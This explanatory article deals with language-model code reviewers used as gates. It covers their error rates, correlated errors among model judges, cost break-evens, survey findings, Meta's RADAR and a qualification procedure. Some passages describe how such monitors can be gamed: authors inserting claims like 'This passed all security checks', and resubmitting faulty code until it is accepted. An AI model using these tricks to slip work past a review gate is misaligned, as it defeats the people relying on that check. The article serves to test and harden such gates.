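Let $p$ be the share of submissions that are faulty, $r$ the false-rejection rate and $a$ the false-acceptance rate. The reviewer wrongly rejects a share $(1-p)r$ of all submissions and rightly rejects a share $p(1-a)$. The share of rejections that hit correct work is therefore

$$\frac{(1-p)\,r}{(1-p)\,r+p\,(1-a)}$$

Farrag's adjudicated rates are $r$ = 3.7% and $a$ = 1.0% for the verdict-only prompt, and $r$ = 5.9% and $a$ = 0.8% for the explain-and-fix prompt. They give these results:

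| Faulty submissions | Rejections that are wrong, verdict-only | Rejections that are wrong, explain-and-fix | Approvals that are wrong, explain-and-fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 65% | 74% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 25% | 35% | 0.09% |
| 30% | 8% | 12% | 0.36% |

The reviewers are the same in every row. With the explain-and-fix prompt, about one in eight rejections is wrong when 30% of submissions are faulty, but about three in four are wrong when only 2% of submissions are faulty.

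The same calculation is simpler with odds. A rejection multiplies the odds that a submission is faulty by $(1-a)/r$, which is about 27 for the verdict-only prompt and 17 for the explain-and-fix prompt. With the explain-and-fix prompt, a rejection is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about 5.6% of submissions are faulty.

Farrag projects what each prompt would produce for every 100 submissions:

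| Per 100 submissions | Verdict-only | Explain-and-fix |
|---|---|---|
| **10 faulty:** correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Faulty programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Defects that the explanation locates | – | 9.9 |
| Fixes that pass the task's tests | – | 9.2 |
| **30 faulty:** correct programs rejected | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Faulty programs rejected | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Defects that the explanation locates | – | 29.6 |
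| Fixes that pass the task's tests | – | 27.7 |

These projections depend heavily on the labels. With the labels from before the final round of checks, 59% of explain-and-fix rejections would be wrong if 10% of changes were faulty, instead of 35%. If 30% were faulty, 27% of rejections would be wrong, instead of 12%. A team that tests its reviewer on poorly checked examples might turn off a gate whose rejections are mostly right.

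Nearly all the approvals were correct on short programs, where the reviewers rarely missed the deliberate bugs. The Django patches that Shen and colleagues used were much harder to judge, and Claude Opus at high effort accepted 45% of the wrong ones. Of the patches that had passed the original tests, 18.6% were wrong. If the same share of patches reaching a gate were wrong, about 10% of those Opus approved would still be wrong, or roughly half the original share. This is a rough estimate because some of the labels marking patches as right or wrong are doubtful.

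A model reviewer's error rates depend on whether it runs before or after the tests. If the tests run first, they remove the obvious faults. The reviewer then sees a smaller share of faulty changes, so a larger share of its rejections are wrong. The remaining faults are also harder to find, so it misses a larger share of them.

### When a stricter prompt pays

A gate can be worth having even if most of its rejections are wrong. Let $C_A$ be the cost of letting a faulty change through and $C_R$ the cost of rejecting a correct one. Compared with letting everything through, the gate pays if

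$$p\,(1-a)\,C_A > (1-p)\,r\,C_R$$

With the explain-and-fix rates and 2% faulty submissions, this is true when a missed fault does more than about 2.9 times as much harm as a false rejection. In many projects the ratio is far higher. The calculation assumes that no later step would have caught the fault and that somebody recognizes and overrules each false rejection.

Choosing between two prompts needs a different comparison. If the stricter prompt raises the false-rejection rate from $r_1$ to $r_2$ and lowers the false-acceptance rate from $a_1$ to $a_2$, it pays when

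$$\frac{C_A}{C_R} > \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{r_2-r_1}{a_1-a_2}$$

The last two columns below show how many times more a missed fault must cost than a false rejection before the stricter choice pays.

| Stricter choice | Extra false rejections (points) | Fewer false acceptances (points) | Break-even, 10% faulty | Break-even, 30% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain-and-fix instead of verdict-only, Farrag's six reviewers | 2.2 | 0.2 | 99 | 26 |
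| The same change for GPT-4o on HumanEval, Jin and Chen | 47.0 | 2.4 | 173 | 45 |
| Verdict first instead of reason first for GPT-4.1 mini, Mahmud | 35.1 | 11.4 | 28 | 7 |

If a false rejection takes a developer 15 minutes to clear up, the first row means that a missed fault must cause about 25 hours of work. A fault in a payment system could easily cause that much, but a misaligned column in an internal report wouldn't.

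The first row is also the least certain, because the difference in false acceptances is small. On the audited programs, the 95% interval for that difference ran from 0.7 points fewer to 0.1 points more. If the true reduction were 0.7 points, the break-even at 10% faulty would fall to about 28. If there were no reduction, the explain-and-fix prompt would never be worth using for its verdicts alone.

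It also provides fixes. When 10% of changes are faulty, the team gets 9.2 fixes that pass the tests and 2.0 extra false rejections, which is worthwhile if each fix saves more than about a fifth of the time that a false rejection wastes. When only 2% are faulty, the team would get 1.8 such fixes and 2.2 extra false rejections, so each fix would have to save more time than a false rejection wastes.

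A team could try to get both benefits by asking for a verdict alone and requesting the explanation and fix only after a NO. If 10% of submissions are faulty, about 13 in 100 would need the second request. Farrag mentions this workflow but did not test it. A model that has already answered NO may invent an objection to match.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a reviewer rejects 6% of correct changes and accepts 20% of faulty ones, and a team adds a second reviewer with the same error rates. The team can block a change if either reviewer rejects it, or only if both do. If each reviewer makes a certain kind of error with probability $e$, and the correlation between their errors is $\phi$, both make it on the same change with probability $e^2+\phi\,e(1-e)$. This gives the following rates for the pair:

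| Errors | False rejection, one NO blocks | False acceptance, one NO blocks | False rejection, two NOs needed | False acceptance, two NOs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent ($\phi$ = 0) | 11.6% | 4.0% | 0.4% | 36.0% |
| Partly shared ($\phi$ = 0.5) | 8.8% | 12.0% | 3.2% | 28.0% |
| Identical ($\phi$ = 1) | 6.0% | 20.0% | 6.0% | 20.0% |

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their errors are independent, blocking a change when either returns NO cuts missed faults to 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, missed faults fall only to 12%. If they always make the same errors, the second reviewer adds cost without catching any more faults.

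Repeated verdicts from one model tend to share the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled several verdicts from each judge on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers built to mislead judges. The correlation between errors in a judge's repeated verdicts was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models.

To predict how well a majority vote would do, they let each question have its own probability $q$ of a right verdict. For a judge with average accuracy $m$ and error correlation $\rho$,

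$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ms,\ (1-m)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

When $\rho$ is close to 1, $s$ is close to 0 and nearly every $q$ is close to either 0 or 1, so a vote can't change much. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, a majority of three would be right 89.6% of the time with independent errors but only 80.5% with $\rho$ = 0.7. In the experiment, the formula's predictions for LLMBar were typically within 0.8 percentage points of the observed accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 points.

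Combining different models helps less than one might hope. Yang and colleagues found that mixed juries also did worse than independent votes would have done. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with the mixed panel of nine judges that Bellibatlu and colleagues cite. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli calculated the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth as

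$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, which gives 2.18 votes for the panel. By the same formula, two judges are worth 1.44, and no number of them could exceed about 2.6.

The judges also tended to make the same mistakes, so their agreement was weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seemed. All nine gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never have all agreed on a wrong answer. On a similar set of sentences, the panel got 77.7% right, while its best member alone got 84.2%.

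Neither study used code, but the overlap in errors probably exists there too. When Mahmud chose three different models to review hardware designs, their vote only matched the best single reviewer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap among models from the same developer, so a team can choose a second model from another developer. But the paper also reports more overlap among accurate models, so two of the best reviewers may still share many errors.

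Disagreement between model reviewers is a good reason to ask a person to look at a change, but agreement is a weaker reason to skip human review. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that an error models share consistently leaves no contradiction to detect. A relevant test may add more than another model because it fails for different reasons.

### How teams use model review

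*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. An agent that reviews its own code has the same blind spots it had when writing it, even in a fresh session.

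In the same survey, 74% of respondents said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. These checks can correct false rejections, but they can't reveal false acceptances, because the reviewer doesn't flag the faults it misses. To learn about those, a team has to record the defects that turn up in production, and only 22% of respondents said their organizations do this.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and analyzed 2,590 survey responses from others there. About 82% had used AI for review. Most respondents thought it had improved the quality and speed of their reviews, but those who used it found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume of changes, perhaps because people with the most to review are the most likely to try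 AI.

Among respondents, 54% said that AI comments miss important issues at least half the time, and 35% said that the comments are inaccurate that often. One interviewee described code authors introducing problems by following comments that looked plausible but made no sense.

Respondents rated review by the author or an AI tool before human review as the most helpful strategy. One advantage is that the author knows what the change is for and can deal with false alarms. Respondents also valued having several agents or several passes review one change, though some interviewees noticed that the reviews sometimes catch the same issues. The ratings are opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not measure whether either strategy reduces defects.

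Estimates of how often model reviewers are right depend on what researchers count. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined 31,073 CodeRabbit review comments that developers had replied to. Developers rejected 56.3% of the comments and accepted 36.4%, and the rest started a discussion. In 43.3% of the rejections (24% of all the comments), the developer said that the problem didn't exist. Another 42.0% of the rejections concerned reasonable suggestions that conflicted with a deliberate compromise or the developer's preferences. If every comment could block a change, these suggestions would hold up working code.

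Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, got a much more favorable result for coding agents' comments on Python projects. They counted a comment as useful if a person marked it as resolved or said they had dealt with it. By this measure, 37,512 of 53,086 comments (71%) were useful.

The difference may come largely from who replies. A developer who agrees with a comment can fix the code and click "resolve" without writing anything, while one who disagrees has more reason to explain. Lin and colleagues' sample contains less than a tenth of the reviewer's 332,693 comments and probably overrepresents rejections. Counting resolved comments probably overstates agreement, because people can also click "resolve" to dismiss a comment. A developer's reaction doesn't prove who was right, and neither study can count the faults the reviewer missed. Their percentages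 therefore can't be used as values for $r$ or $a$.

A model reviewer can slow a team down even when developers find its comments useful. Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, studied a reviewer based on GPT-4 at the appliance maker Beko. Developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved, but the average time to close a pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. Human reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, so the model's comments mostly added to the work. The time rose in two of the three projects and fell by about half in the third, which suggests that other differences between the projects mattered too.

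### Blocking, advising and asking for a test

The cost of an error depends on what happens after the verdict.

| Design | After a NO | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The change waits until the reviewer approves it or a person overrules the verdict. | False rejections delay correct work or lead to harmful edits. |
| Advisory | A person reads the objection and decides. | The person may stop checking carefully. |
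| Test-backed | The change waits only if a test shows the fault. | Faults that are hard to test get through. |

Letting a model's review block changes does the most harm when an agent wrote the code. A person can recognize a false rejection and dispute it, but an agent usually edits the code. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol did this after nearly every false alarm. Few of its edits broke anything, but it had a clear specification and could run the code, and not every pipeline provides both.

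Allowing retries also raises a gate's false-acceptance rate. Suppose a reviewer accepts a certain faulty change in 20% of runs. If the author can resubmit it unchanged and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of three attempts is accepted is $1-0.8^3$, or about 49%. Keeping the first verdict for unchanged code would prevent this, but someone still has to be able to overrule a false rejection.

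An advisory gate leaves the decision to a person, but if people nearly always follow the model's verdict, it in effect approves or blocks the change. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests by AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Approval of human pull requests fell in the same projects over the same period. The reviewers may have learned that the agents' work was good, but the study interprets the pattern as habituation under a growing workload.

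A test-backed gate requires the reviewer to support its objection with a failing test. In an invented example, 10% of submissions are faulty, and the reviewer has the explain-and-fix error rates. It produces a failing test for 60% of its correct rejections and for 20% of its false ones, because it sometimes misreads the requirement when writing the test. As a result, 15% of the rejections with a test are wrong, compared with 52% of those without one. It would make sense to block a change when the rejection includes a failing test and to send the other rejections to a person as advice.

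Evidence for this design is limited. Jin and Chen's fix-guided filter removed many false rejections but also cleared some faulty programs. Farrag adds that a project's existing tests may not cover the behavior a change introduces, so someone may have to write new ones.

At Meta, people review code changes by default, but a model's approval can make their review unnecessary. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR. It first excludes certain authors, sources and kinds of code. A separate model then scores each change for the risk of causing an incident. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify, but the limit for trusted automated sources is 50%. Next, a language model reviews the code. It must place every part of the change in a category such as formatting or dead-code removal, find no sign of risk, and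 report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Automated checks follow, and people review the changes that don't qualify.

In this design, a false rejection does little harm, because the change only gets the human review it would have needed anyway. The team can therefore use a strict reviewer and focus on not approving faulty changes. RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Engineers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and those changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR handles changes that already looked safe, which could explain much of the difference. The comparison can't show how much the language model contributed.

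### Qualifying a gate

A team should test the reviewer on the team's own code before letting its verdicts block or approve changes. The procedure below is inferred from the experiments. They demonstrated the problems that each step addresses, such as wrong labels, verdicts that flip between runs and the influence of wording, but they did not test the steps together in a working gate. The sample sizes come from standard statistics, and the trial period and retesting rules are ordinary engineering caution.

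1. **Collect changes with known outcomes.** For the faulty set, use real changes that the team later had to repair, in the form in which the author first submitted them. Artificial bugs are easier to catch, as Mahmud found with hardware designs. For the correct set, use changes that have run for a long time without a repair and that pass strong tests. Some will still contain undiscovered faults, so a person should investigate each rejection before counting it as false. Private and recent code is best, because a model may remember public fixes.

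2. **Fix the whole set-up.** Write down the exact model version, prompt, settings and tools, and what else the reviewer sees. Decide how the software extracts the verdict and what happens when it can't. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. A gate with a similar rule could approve changes because of a formatting error. An unreadable answer should go to a person, and the team should keep the raw response.

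3. **Measure both error rates.** The test set doesn't need the same share of faulty changes as real submissions, because the two rates come from separate groups. It does need to be large enough. If the reviewer rejects 6 of 100 correct changes, the 95% interval for $r$ runs from about 3% to 12%. At 10% faulty submissions, anywhere from 20% to 53% of rejections could then be wrong. A reviewer that catches all of 50 faulty changes could still be missing almost 6% of such faults.

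4. **Rerun and reword.** Run the exact prompt several times to get the rerun baseline, then try a few wordings that ask for the same thing. Also add a sentence such as "This passed all security checks" to the descriptions of both correct and faulty changes. If it alters the verdicts, authors can influence the gate by what they write, and the team should remove such claims from the reviewer's input or have software check them. Choose the final prompt on one part of the set and measure its error rates on the other, since the best of several prompts will usually look better than it is.

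5. **Estimate the share of faulty submissions and apply the costs.** Run the reviewer on incoming changes for a while without acting on its verdicts. If it rejects a share $R$ of them, then

$$p=\frac{R-r}{1-a-r}$$

If a reviewer rejects 15% of submissions, the explain-and-fix rates imply that about 10% are faulty. If it rejects 7%, they imply that about 1% are faulty and that more than four-fifths of the rejections are wrong. The estimate is unreliable when $R$ is close to $r$. The team has to use its own error rates, and can then decide whether the verdict should block changes, only advise, or need a test to support it.

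6. **Keep checking the approvals.** Once the gate is running, people will mostly see its rejections. A team that wants to know about missed faults has to inspect a random sample of approved changes and trace production defects back to the verdicts that let them through. This takes patience. Even 300 approvals without a fault would show only that fewer than about 1% are faulty.

7. **Test again after any change to the prompt or the model.** A newer or larger model isn't always a better reviewer. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between a judge and the next larger or newer one in its family, and only two showed a clear improvement. The gate also needs a new test when the submissions change, for example when a team starts using a different model to write code. The error rates may then differ even though the reviewer is the same.

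Little evidence supports two apparent shortcuts for a gate, sampling several verdicts and setting a threshold on the model's stated confidence. Farrag lists both as untested. RADAR uses a confidence threshold, but only together with its other checks. In Mahmud's study, several models' confidence was close to its maximum even when their verdicts were wrong. A team that wants to use either method can include it in step 2 and measure the complete gate, counting a change as rejected only when the whole procedure would block it.
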